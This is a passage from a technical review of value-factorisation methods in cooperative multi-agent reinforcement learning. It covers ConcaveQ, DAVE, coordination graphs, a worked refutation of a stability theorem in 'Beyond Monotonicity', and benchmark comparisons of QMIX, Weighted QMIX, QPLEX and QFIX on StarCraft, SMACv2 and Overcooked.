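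Agents can no longer tell from their utilities which action to take, so ConcaveQ trains a separate policy for each agent to use during execution. It uses soft actor-critic, which adjusts action probabilities to raise the joint value, with a bonus for randomness in the choice of action. This brings back relative overgeneralisation. In the penalty game, playing A more often raises the expected payoff only if the agent's partner already plays A more than 37.5% of the time, the same threshold as for VDN.

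ConcaveQ still performed well. Li and colleagues ran seven methods three times each on a predator-prey task with a penalty of −2 for hunting alone, and only ConcaveQ and Weighted QMIX achieved high rewards. In a StarCraft battle, removing either the search or the separate policies lowered ConcaveQ's performance. The search can therefore be useful even if it doesn't find the best joint action every time.

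### Sampling whole joint actions

Xu and colleagues' method, DAVE, also gives each agent a separate policy but changes several agents' actions at once. It draws M joint actions from the current policies, finds the one with the highest joint value, and trains every agent to choose its part of that action more often. In the penalty game, a single sample of (A, A) therefore moves both agents towards A, even if each would lose by moving alone.

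If both policies start out uniform, ten samples include (A, A) with probability 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%. If each policy plays A only 5% of the time, the probability falls to about 2.5%. With eight agents and ten actions each, the probability that ten uniform samples include a particular joint action is about one in ten million, so the policies must already give a good joint action a much higher probability before the search is likely to find it.

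DAVE therefore adds an exploration step that favours actions the current policies rarely choose. It trains a network to reconstruct past states and joint actions, and encourages the joint action the network reconstructs worst, since that is probably the least familiar.

Bootstrapped targets in DAVE use the average joint value of the sampled actions instead of their maximum. Xu and colleagues chose the average because the maximum of a few samples varies too much. In their tests, DAVE solved the penalty game within 400 interactions. On three StarCraft maps, it failed with one sample (M = 1), which leaves no other sample to choose from, but performed well with M = 10. Increasing M further brought smaller gains.

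### Using the action actually taken

Another kind of target avoids the search for a maximum altogether. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the next joint action that the team really took:

y = r + γ Qtot(h′, a′), where a′ is the recorded next joint action.

This target estimates the value of the team's behaviour, including its exploratory moves. Suppose the agents in the penalty game explore with ε = 0.05 and the learner knows the payoffs. If both agents prefer A, the average target one step earlier is 6.64 instead of 7.92, because one of them sometimes chooses another action and incurs the penalty. The average target is −0.39 if neither prefers A and −11.17 if only one does.

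SARSA therefore never treats a poor joint action as the best one available, but it does not correct the agents' rankings either. Another problem is that the next action recorded in the replay buffer may come from a policy the agents no longer use.

A common extension, TD(λ), averages targets that use different numbers of real rewards before bootstrapping. The target that uses n rewards has a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is between 0 and 1. A larger λ makes the average depend more on rewards the team received and less on the mixer's estimates, but it also increases the target's variance.

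### Passing messages between agents

If the agents can communicate during execution, they can find the maximum joint value together. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) connects pairs of agents in a graph and learns a payoff table for each connected pair. The joint value is the average of the agents' utilities plus the average of the pairs' payoffs.

To maximise this value, each agent sends every neighbour one number for each of the neighbour's actions. The number is the best total that the sender, and the agents connected to the neighbour through it, can contribute if the neighbour takes that action. In the penalty game, with all utilities at zero, agent 1's message to agent 2 is 8 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. Agent 2 therefore chooses A, and agent 2's message leads agent 1 to choose A too.

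Agents can't break ties through messages alone. In the matching game, each agent learns that either action can earn 1, so the agents still need a shared rule, such as choosing the first letter.

With eight agents, ten actions each and a payoff table for every pair, one round of messages takes roughly 5,000 operations. The messages are guaranteed to settle on the right values only if the graph has no cycles, and a graph that connects every pair in a team of three or more always has them. Subtracting each message's average often makes the messages settle in graphs with cycles, but this is not guaranteed.

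In the experiments, the extra connections mattered more than the guarantee. In a predator-prey task with eight agents and a penalty of −2, VDN and QMIX earned no reward, while a graph connecting every pair of agents succeeded in every run. With the agents connected in a line or a star, neither of which has cycles, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches may have involved only agents that were not connected. They also tested a different joint value, searching for its maximum one agent at a time, as ConcaveQ does. It learned extremely slowly, which they attribute to the imperfect search.

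Message passing can also give agents information they have not observed, because each payoff table depends on both agents' histories. In a second task, a coin toss at every step decided whether catching prey earned 1 or −1, and the result was visible only near one corner of the grid. One agent could watch the corner while the others hunted elsewhere. Agents using the fully connected graph learned a nearly optimal strategy, while those trained with VDN, QMIX or QTRAN had to learn to herd the prey into the corner first. But the agents must exchange messages before every action, which many applications do not allow.

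### The claim that training corrects itself

*Beyond Monotonicity* argues that agents with an unrestricted mixer can choose good joint actions without a search or messages. Its central claim is that when agents mostly follow their own utilities, training moves away from every perfect fit that violates the individual-global-max condition and settles on one that satisfies it.

The analysis covers one-step games with fixed payoffs y(a) and a single best joint action u*. It treats the mixer as fixed and the utilities, q, as the quantities being learned. Each agent chooses its actions with a softmax policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(utility/τ). At a low temperature τ, the agent almost always takes its top-scoring action. The loss is

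L(q) = Σₐ μ(a; q) (y(a) − Qtot(a; q))²,

where μ(a; q) is the probability that the team takes joint action a. Changing a utility affects this loss in two ways, by changing the joint values and by changing how often the team takes each joint action. According to *Beyond Monotonicity*, the effect on the team's choices is what makes training correct itself.

The theorem assumes that every agent has a unique top-scoring action, that τ is small, and that any small change in the utilities that spoils a perfect fit changes some joint value in proportion. Under these assumptions, perfect fits that satisfy the condition are stable, while those that violate it are saddle points. At a saddle point, training can come to rest, but the loss falls in at least one direction, so a small disturbance can restart training.

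To find such a direction, the proof takes an agent whose greedy action isn't part of u*. It raises the agent's utility for its part of u* and lowers the utility of its current choice by the same amount. If g is the current greedy joint action, the theorem gives the curvature of the loss in this direction as approximately

−(2/τ) [y(u*) − y(g)].

Since u* pays more than g, this is negative, which would mean that the loss curves downwards.

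### Why the theorem is false

The loss is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it is never negative, and it is zero at a perfect fit. Every perfect fit is therefore a global minimum, whichever joint action the agents select greedily. This means the loss cannot curve downwards there.

Differentiating the loss twice shows what happened to the supposed correction. Every term that involves a change in μ also contains at least one error y(a) − Qtot(a), and all the errors are zero. What remains is

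curvature = 2 Σₐ μ(a) × (rate of change of Qtot(a))²,

which is never negative. The payoffs don't appear in it at all, because the loss measures how accurately the mixer predicts a payoff, regardless of whether that payoff is high or low.

A single agent with two actions is enough for a counterexample. Let the payoffs be 1 for A and 0 for B, the mixer f(q) = −q, and the utilities −1 for A and 0 for B. The mixer fits both payoffs exactly, but the agent prefers B and earns 0. If the utilities move to −1 + x and y, the loss becomes

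π(A)x² + π(B)y²,

where π(A) and π(B) are the probabilities of the two actions. Both are positive, so any small disturbance raises the loss and gradient descent brings the utilities back. In the direction used by the proof, the curvature is 2π(A) + 2π(B) = 2 at every temperature. The theorem's formula gives −2/τ, or −20 for τ = 0.1.

The penalty game without action C is a two-agent counterexample. With the mixer 8 − 20q₁ − 20q₂ + 32q₁q₂ and utilities of 0 for A and 1 for B, greedy agents choose (B, B) and earn 0. The curvature in the direction that raises agent 1's utility for A and lowers its utility for B is at least 288, whereas the formula gives −16/τ.

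This game also shows a separate mistake in the proof. The proof changes one agent's action and assumes that the resulting joint action, g′, has a higher payoff than g because g isn't the best. But if agent 1 switches to A while agent 2 stays on B, the payoff falls from 0 to −12. The proof derives the curvature as a negative constant times y(g′) − y(g), so its own formula gives a positive curvature here. The theorem's statement avoids this problem by using y(u*) instead of y(g′), but the two are equal only if a single agent has the wrong action.

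The appendix also contradicts the theorem. Its argument that perfect fits satisfying the condition are stable relies on a positive curvature of 2 × (rate of change of Qtot(g′))². That calculation assumes only that the fit is perfect, so it applies equally to perfect fits that violate the condition.

The claim fails in these games even with random exploration. At a perfect fit, the error is zero for every joint action, so no action the agents try produces a gradient. Ordinary training also lacks the supposed correction. Tao and colleagues note that the epsilon-greedy policy affects which samples the learner trains on but receives no gradient itself.

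The conference version, which AAAI published in March 2026, doesn't fix these problems. It contains the same theorem and proof sketch, and leaves out the appendix with the full proofs, the ablation experiments and the tasks with no gain.

### What the experiments found

The method performed well despite the faulty theorem. *Beyond Monotonicity* tests it on two one-step games with epsilon-greedy exploration. Game A is the penalty game with a best payoff of 12 instead of 8. In Game B, the team earns 12 if both agents choose action A, 10 if at least one chooses action C, and 0 otherwise.

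The unrestricted mixer fit the payoffs accurately, and both agents learned to rank A first in both games, so the team earned 12. In Game A, for example, agent 1 learned utilities of 8.1 for A and −4.3 for B. QTRAN and QPLEX also found the best joint action in both games, but QMIX's agents earned 0 in Game A and 10 in Game B.

For larger tasks, the method adds SARSA targets with TD(λ) and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. It uses SARSA targets because the greedy joint action no longer reliably maximises the joint value. The bonus comes from random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large in rarely visited states.

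With both additions, the unrestricted mixer clearly outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps (3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z). It also did best on three Google Research Football tasks, in which agents control players in short attacking scenarios. Each comparison used five runs.

Without the new targets and the exploration bonus, however, the unrestricted mixer did very poorly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, in line with Xu and colleagues' results. *Beyond Monotonicity* itself concludes from this ablation that the monotonicity constraint helps in most cases.

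Even with the additions, the method did not improve on QMIX on two other StarCraft maps. On 5m_vs_6m, it learned more slowly but eventually reached a similar win rate. On MMM2, it was slightly slower, with otherwise very similar results.

### What could explain the successes

In the one-step games, the outcome must depend on what happens before training reaches a perfect fit. The gradient on a utility is the error multiplied by the mixer's slope. If the slope is positive, a joint action with a higher reward than predicted raises the utilities of the chosen actions, and the agents keep choosing it. A lower reward than predicted reduces those utilities, and the agents eventually switch to another joint action. When agents mostly act greedily, this resembles a search for joint actions that do better than expected.

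With a negative slope, the same process drives agents away from joint actions that turn out better than predicted. A monotonic mixer prevents this. With an unrestricted mixer, success may depend on the starting weights and on which joint actions the agents try early. *Beyond Monotonicity* reports that the unrestricted mixer consistently found the best joint action with epsilon-greedy exploration but failed with uniform exploration. The mirror-image argument explains the failure, since under uniform exploration the data favour neither ranking. Near-greedy exploration breaks that symmetry because the data then depend on the agents' preferences. This can favour the right ranking, but nobody has shown that it always does.

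In the football tasks, the method improved slowly at first and then rapidly. *Beyond Monotonicity* attributes this to training that stayed near unstable perfect fits before escaping them. But perfect fits are not unstable in this way, and the late jump could equally have come from agents needing to explore for a long time before they could score regularly.

The new targets are a more likely explanation for the results on the larger tasks, because they remove the false maximum that undermines QMIX when its constraint is dropped. The exploration bonus may also help. *Beyond Monotonicity* added each of these to ordinary QMIX and neither consistently improved it, so they don't seem to help mixers in general. This is some evidence for combining them with an unconstrained mixer, but it doesn't show that the tasks require non-monotonic joint values.

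Other experiments give mixed evidence about the constraint itself. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) describes a mixer built from continued fractions, which performed as well or slightly better on three StarCraft maps when the constraint was relaxed. But Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that removing monotonicity slowed learning in two methods that choose actions with separate policies. Those methods don't use the mixer to find a greedy joint action, so a false maximum can't explain the slower learning. The constraint may also help by giving the learner fewer functions to choose from.

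Tuning could account for much of the reported advantage in StarCraft. Hu and colleagues tuned ordinary QMIX separately for each map, changing settings such as the optimiser, the network size and the length of exploration. The tuned version won 100% of battles on 3s_vs_5z and corridor, and 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. *Beyond Monotonicity* reports its gains on the same three maps, and on the first two a monotonic mixer left no room for a higher win rate.

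## What benchmark results show about the limit

How much monotonicity reduces performance in a larger task depends on how often agents encounter payoffs like those of the penalty game, and on whether training still finds good policies when they do. Monotonic mixers often fail in tasks designed to penalise uncoordinated action, but a well-tuned one is hard to outperform in StarCraft battles.

### Tasks built to be non-monotonic

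In early tests from 2019, Son and colleagues trained QTRAN, VDN and QMIX on a hunting game in which two predators chase one prey on a grid, or four predators chase two. The team earns 1 if at least two predators catch a prey at the same time, but loses P if only one does, with P set to 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. At 1.5, the ratio of penalty to reward is the same as in the penalty game.

With the lowest penalty, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to hunt, though VDN and QMIX took longer. With two predators and higher penalties, VDN and QMIX agents mostly tried to avoid penalties. With four predators, they ran away from the prey. QTRAN did better, but its original version never reached a positive reward in the hardest setting, with four predators and a penalty of 1.5. The score of the tighter variant, QTRAN-alt, rose over 10 million training steps.

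Their second task is about sharing a resource. Ten agents each choose a usage level from 0 to 9, and a weighted sum of these levels gives the total usage x. The team's reward is

x × exp(−(x − μ)²/σ²),

which is highest when x is close to a target μ. Using more helps when the other agents use little but hurts when they have already reached the target, so the payoffs contain reversals. VDN and QMIX still found the best policy when exploration decreased over time. They did much worse when exploration stayed fully random.

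Son and colleagues explain that VDN and QMIX settle on a local optimum near the joint actions they have sampled most, and that this is also the global optimum when the task has one target. A harder version of the task has several targets and a tempting policy that earns only half the best reward. There, they learned poor policies even with decreasing exploration, while both QTRAN variants earned much more.

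The 2020 experiments with Weighted QMIX used a larger hunt, with eight predators and a penalty of 2 for attempting a capture alone. QMIX never earned a positive reward. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task, and QTRAN solved it more slowly. QPLEX failed, although it can represent every joint value that satisfies the individual-global-max condition, and two actor-critic methods that do not restrict the joint value also failed. A method can therefore fail this task for reasons other than monotonicity.

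### Why the penalty of 2 is a test of exploration

In 2026, Tao and colleagues tested methods on this hunt with penalties of 0, 2 and 5. A joint catch earns 10 and removes the prey and the predators that caught it, so eight predators can make at most four catches and earn 40. With no penalty, every method did well. With a penalty of 2, Weighted QMIX performed adequately. With a penalty of 5, agents trained with the earlier methods avoided the capture action and earned about 0, while multi-round factorisation still performed well.

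The limit on what a monotonic mixer can represent doesn't explain QMIX's failure at a penalty of 2. In a one-step version with two predators and six actions each, the exact monotonic fit under uniform exploration has a squared error of 28.6 if both agents rank capture first and 130.9 if they rank it last, so it strongly favours hunting. Tao and colleagues find that the best joint action is a stable point for ideal QMIX at every exploration rate. As described earlier, QMIX did learn to hunt when exploration decreased more slowly.

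The reason may be that a mixer behaves much like a sum early in training. For an additive learner, capture is the better action only if the partner chooses it often enough:

| Penalty for a lone attempt | Partner must choose capture more than | Partner's rate when acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% of the time | 16.7% |
| 5 | 25% of the time | 16.7% |

With a penalty of 2, random exploration just clears the 14.3% threshold. If neither agent prefers capture yet, each chooses it with probability ε/6, which falls below the threshold once ε drops below about 0.86. On the usual schedule, where ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, that happens after about 7,500 steps. On a million-step schedule, it happens after about 150,000. With a penalty of 5, no amount of independent exploration is enough, and QMIX failed on every schedule. The calculation covers only one step and two predators,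 so it can't establish what happens with eight, but it is consistent with both results.

Tao and colleagues also generated random payoff tables, five for each setting, in which the team earns a positive reward only if the agents agree on one of a few joint actions. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions have a positive payoff. QMIX found joint actions with payoffs close to the lowest positive one, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX did moderately well, and multi-round factorisation found the best joint action every time. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions have a positive payoff, and even multi-round factorisation struggled.

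Agents in multi-round factorisation also see the team's previous choice, which gives them an advantage over agents in the other methods. To separate the effect of this information from that of the new targets, Tao and colleagues tested a variant that gives agents the same information but keeps the original joint values as targets in every round. The variant did worse than the full method in the hunt and the random tables, so the extra information alone does not explain the gains there.

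### StarCraft with longer exploration

The Weighted QMIX experiments also extended exploration in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge from 50,000 steps to a million. Longer exploration adds more poor joint actions to the replay buffer, and a monotonic mixer then has to fit their values. A loss that gives those actions less weight should work better in this setting.

On two of the easier maps, 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, both versions of Weighted QMIX clearly outperformed all other methods under the longer exploration schedule. Both versions also solved bane_vs_bane, which has 24 agents, with either schedule, while QMIX did not. On 6h_vs_8z, one of the hardest maps, only Weighted QMIX with the longer schedule learned a good policy.

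The results were reversed on two other hard maps. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, longer exploration helped no method, and ordinary QMIX came close to solving the task. On corridor, only QMIX with long exploration won any battles. Weighted QMIX did significantly better on corridor after a change to the architecture of its second joint value network, so its earlier failure there came at least partly from that network.

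In 2026, Tao and colleagues also found that Weighted QMIX did poorly on 3s_vs_5z and 5m_vs_6m. They suggest that its critic can hardly tell actions apart because information about the actions makes up only a small part of its input. On 3s_vs_5z, they replaced the critic with their own and made agents explore jointly instead of independently. They conclude that the original critic and independent exploration had both contributed to the gap with QMIX. They also blame the weighting itself, since giving a sample a low weight is much like discarding it.

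### What tuning did to the rankings

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) retested these methods after tuning each one, in another version of their study of implementation details, *Revisiting the Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They searched over settings such as the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, buffer size and length of exploration on two maps, then used each method's best general settings everywhere. The table gives median win rates over five runs on five of their nine StarCraft maps. The last row averages all nine maps and a predator-prey task.

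| | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **corridor** | 98% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| **6h_vs_8z** | 87% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| **3s5z_vs_3s6z** | 43% | 75% | 68% | 6% |
| **MMM2** | 96% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| **27m_vs_30m** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **Average score** | 91.2% | 94.9% | 92.5% | 67.4% |

The two most striking results from 2020 did not recur. Weighted QMIX won 96% of battles on the corridor map, where it had failed in 2020. QMIX won 84% on 6h_vs_8z, where only Weighted QMIX had learned a good policy in 2020. Even VDN, which can represent only sums of per-agent values, won 87% on 6h_vs_8z.

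The length of exploration may explain part of the change on 6h_vs_8z. Hu and colleagues report that lengthening it from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised QMIX's win rate there by 38%, but that a million steps made training collapse. The 2020 comparison had tried only 50,000 and a million, so it would have missed a setting in between that suited QMIX. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they are not directly comparable. For example, Hu and colleagues ran eight games in parallel, and found that the Adam optimiser helped greatly when new samples arrived quickly but led to overfitting when they arrived slowly.

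Hu and colleagues conclude that performance gets worse as the constraint gets weaker, with QMIX ahead of QPLEX, then Weighted QMIX, then LICA, a policy-based method that lacks the constraint and averaged 29.2%. The ordering is weak evidence for their conclusion. VDN has the strictest constraint but scored below QPLEX, and LICA differs from QMIX in much more than its mixer. Weighted QMIX chooses actions using the same kind of monotonic mixer as QMIX, so its low scores on three maps are more likely to come from its critic, its weights or its settings. One of those three maps was also one of the two used for tuning.

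The comparison also has little power to detect the effect of a richer mixer. Most of the gap between VDN and QMIX comes from one map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On the other eight, VDN averages 96.4% and QMIX 96.8%. If replacing a sum with a monotonic mixer barely changes the results on these maps, going beyond monotonicity is unlikely to improve them much. Medians over five runs can also hide failures, since a method that wins every battle in three runs and none in the other two has a median of 100%.

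### Can the constraint help learning?

Learning slowed when Hu and colleagues removed monotonicity from two methods with separate policies, which is the most direct evidence that monotonicity helps. They explain that requiring non-negative weights halves each weight's range, so the space of possible mixers shrinks by a factor of 2 for every weight. This count exaggerates the benefit, because some of the excluded mixers are mirror images of permitted ones and can produce the same joint values.

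They also prove that monotonic mixers can represent any "purely cooperative" task. The result does little to show which real tasks qualify, because the definition already excludes cases where raising one agent's utility has to lower the joint value. They argue that StarCraft and predator-prey qualify because the rewards can be divided fairly among the agents. But dividing a reward doesn't make it additive. If a catch earns 10 and needs two predators, the payoff is 10 when both choose capture and 0 otherwise, however the team shares the credit.

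That table is monotonic, though, and the sum of per-agent values that fits it most closely still makes capture the best action for both agents. The sum is 7.5 if both choose capture, 2.5 if one does and −2.5 if neither does. This is consistent with the tuned results on a predator-prey task that rewards only catches, where QMIX scored 40 and VDN 39.

For tasks with penalties, Hu and colleagues suggest changing the reward. They replaced the −12 in the penalty game with −0.5, and QMIX learned a value of 8.0 for both agents choosing A and −0.3 for every other joint action. These values are close to the best monotonic fit, 8 and −0.25. Hu and colleagues take this result to show that some non-monotonic games merely have badly designed rewards.

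The new table is still non-monotonic, since A remains worse than B when the partner plays B, but the conflict is now small enough for QMIX to choose well. Reshaping the payoffs is safe only if the partner reliably plays A. If the partner plays A 10% of the time, A earns −10 on average under the original payoffs and B earns −1.2. Under the reshaped payoffs, A appears to earn 0.35 and B −0.05, so an agent would choose A and receive the real penalty most of the time.

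Tuning can also change the outcome in a non-monotonic game without any change to the reward. In Mahajan and colleagues' game, action C guarantees 10, while action A can earn slightly more but risks earning 0. Hu and colleagues tested a version with the higher payoff raised from 10.4 to 12, and their tuned QMIX found the best joint action. Even with the payoff at 12, an exact monotonic fit to evenly spread data would lead the agents to settle for 10, so the tuned agents' success must have come from uneven data or from the path training took.

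### Why StarCraft is nearly monotonic

Tao and colleagues offer two reasons for QMIX's strong results in StarCraft. The first is that one agent's action in a single step changes the return very little. On 3s_vs_5z, the maximum return before scaling is 1,000, of which 750 comes from damage, 50 from kills and 200 from winning. An agent that picks a poor target for one step loses a little of the damage reward, without a sudden drop like the one from 8 to −12 in the penalty game.

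The second is that the best action is often also the best on average. In their example, two agents face three enemies, A, B and C. The team scores 2 if both agents fire at the same enemy, 1 if they fire at different ones, −1 if only one agent fires and −2 if neither does. Enemy A is slightly weaker than the others, so each agent that fires at A adds 0.1 to the score.

These payoffs are non-monotonic because each agent should attack whichever enemy its partner attacks. But against a partner choosing at random, attacking A averages 0.875, while attacking B or C averages 0.775, so relative overgeneralisation helps the team by leading both agents to attack A. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on both agents recognising the same enemy as the weakest. If all three enemies were equally strong, the averages would be equal and the agents would need another way to agree on a target,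 as in the matching game.

In multi-round factorisation, the share of final actions that come from later rounds is a rough measure of how often a single monotonic fit falls short. In the hunt, the second round supplied about 30% of final actions with no penalty and nearly 50% with the highest penalty. In StarCraft it supplied around 20%, and third rounds supplied about 5% across both benchmarks. These shares probably overstate how much monotonicity hurts performance, since QMIX does well in the hunt without a penalty, even though the second round changed almost a third of the choices there. A second round can also help by letting agents learn what the others intend, which is how Tao and colleagues explain its slight benefit in StarCraft.

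In their StarCraft comparison, multi-round factorisation was best or within 0.05 of the best on six maps and never among the worst. QMIX was among the best on three maps and the worst on one. NA²Q, another monotonic method, was among the best on four and never the worst. QPLEX was among the best on one map and the worst on three, and QTRAN was among the best on one and the worst on five. Multi-round factorisation and QMIX differed only slightly on 6h_vs_8z.

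These results are hard to compare with others because they use a different reward. The original PyMARL code takes the absolute value of rewards, so agents can earn more by letting enemies recover their shields and then damaging them again. Tao and colleagues removed the absolute value to prevent this. Enemy shields recover on 3s_vs_5z, a map where several papers report gains over QMIX, so some differences between methods could reflect how well each exploits the reward rather than how well it fights.

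### QFIX on newer benchmarks

SMACv2 is a newer version of the StarCraft challenge that varies unit types at random. Baisero and colleagues tested VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and three additive versions of QFIX on nine of its scenarios, which combine three races with teams of 5, 10 or 20. They ran each method five times per scenario, for 10 million steps each time.

QMIX often learned quickly at first but fell behind by the end in six of the nine scenarios. QPLEX did very well in four, underperformed in three and was unstable in two. The QFIX methods improved on the VDN and QMIX mixers they extend, and matched or slightly outperformed QPLEX in the combined results. QFIX-sum, the version built on VDN, was the only method whose chance of beating each of the others in a random pair of runs was statistically reliably above 50%.

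A larger network doesn't explain the improvement. For teams of five in one race, QMIX's mixer has about 38,000 parameters, QPLEX's has 135,000 and QFIX-sum's has 20,000. Baisero and colleagues also enlarged QMIX's mixer to 166,000 parameters and shrank the mixer of QFIX-mono, which is built on QMIX, from 54,000 to 29,000. Neither change made much difference over six scenarios. Tuning is also unlikely to have favoured QFIX, because QFIX used settings that others had already optimised for the existing methods.

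It is less clear that the improvement comes from representing more joint values. These versions of QFIX and QPLEX use state-only weights, so neither is IGM-complete. They can still represent reversals that QMIX cannot, but nobody has measured how often such reversals occur in SMACv2. Tao and colleagues consider SMACv2's payoffs nearly monotonic as well, because it keeps the original reward design. In their SMACv2 tests, multi-round factorisation earned slightly higher returns than QMIX but had a similar win rate.

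The choice of measure matters even more for QPLEX. In Baisero and colleagues' tests, QPLEX ranked above QMIX, and QMIX above VDN, by average return. By win rate, QPLEX ranked below the other two, which were about equal. Baisero and colleagues treat return as the main result because the methods are trained to maximise it. Many StarCraft papers report only win rates, which here would have led to the opposite conclusion about whether QPLEX's richer class helps. QFIX did well on both measures.

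Overcooked, a cooking game in which agents prepare and serve dishes together, avoids one of these complications. Every agent sees the full state, so leaving histories out of the weights does no harm. Over five kitchen layouts, with 20 runs each, the QFIX methods matched or exceeded the average return of VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning, with the largest gains on the harder layouts. QFIX-mono did best on the three hardest. Baisero and colleagues left out QPLEX because the code library lacked it.

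QMIX did worse than VDN on some Overcooked layouts. A monotonic mixer can represent any sum VDN can, so a limit on what QMIX can represent cannot explain this. Baisero and colleagues suggest that simpler methods benefit because agents can finish dishes without coordinating closely. If so, some of QFIX-mono's advantage over QMIX may come from easier training. In Overcooked, QFIX also had an extra loss that kept its correction small for the first 500,000 steps, and the other methods had no equivalent.

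### Monotonic mixers inside newer methods

Recent methods often add to monotonic mixing instead of replacing it. Multi-round factorisation and QFIX-mono both use a monotonic mixer to keep each agent's choice simple and a separate network to handle the values the mixer cannot fit.

The additions require more computation. With K rounds and N agents, Tao and colleagues put the computation for multi-round factorisation in proportion to K(N + 1), compared with N for QMIX. For eight agents and three rounds, that is 27 units against 8, although stopping early reduces it during execution. In a task like the hunt with a penalty of 5, the extra computation yields a policy that QMIX did not find on any exploration schedule they tried. On most StarCraft maps it adds a few percentage points at best, and a team that already uses QMIX might gain more by first tuning its optimiser and exploration schedule.
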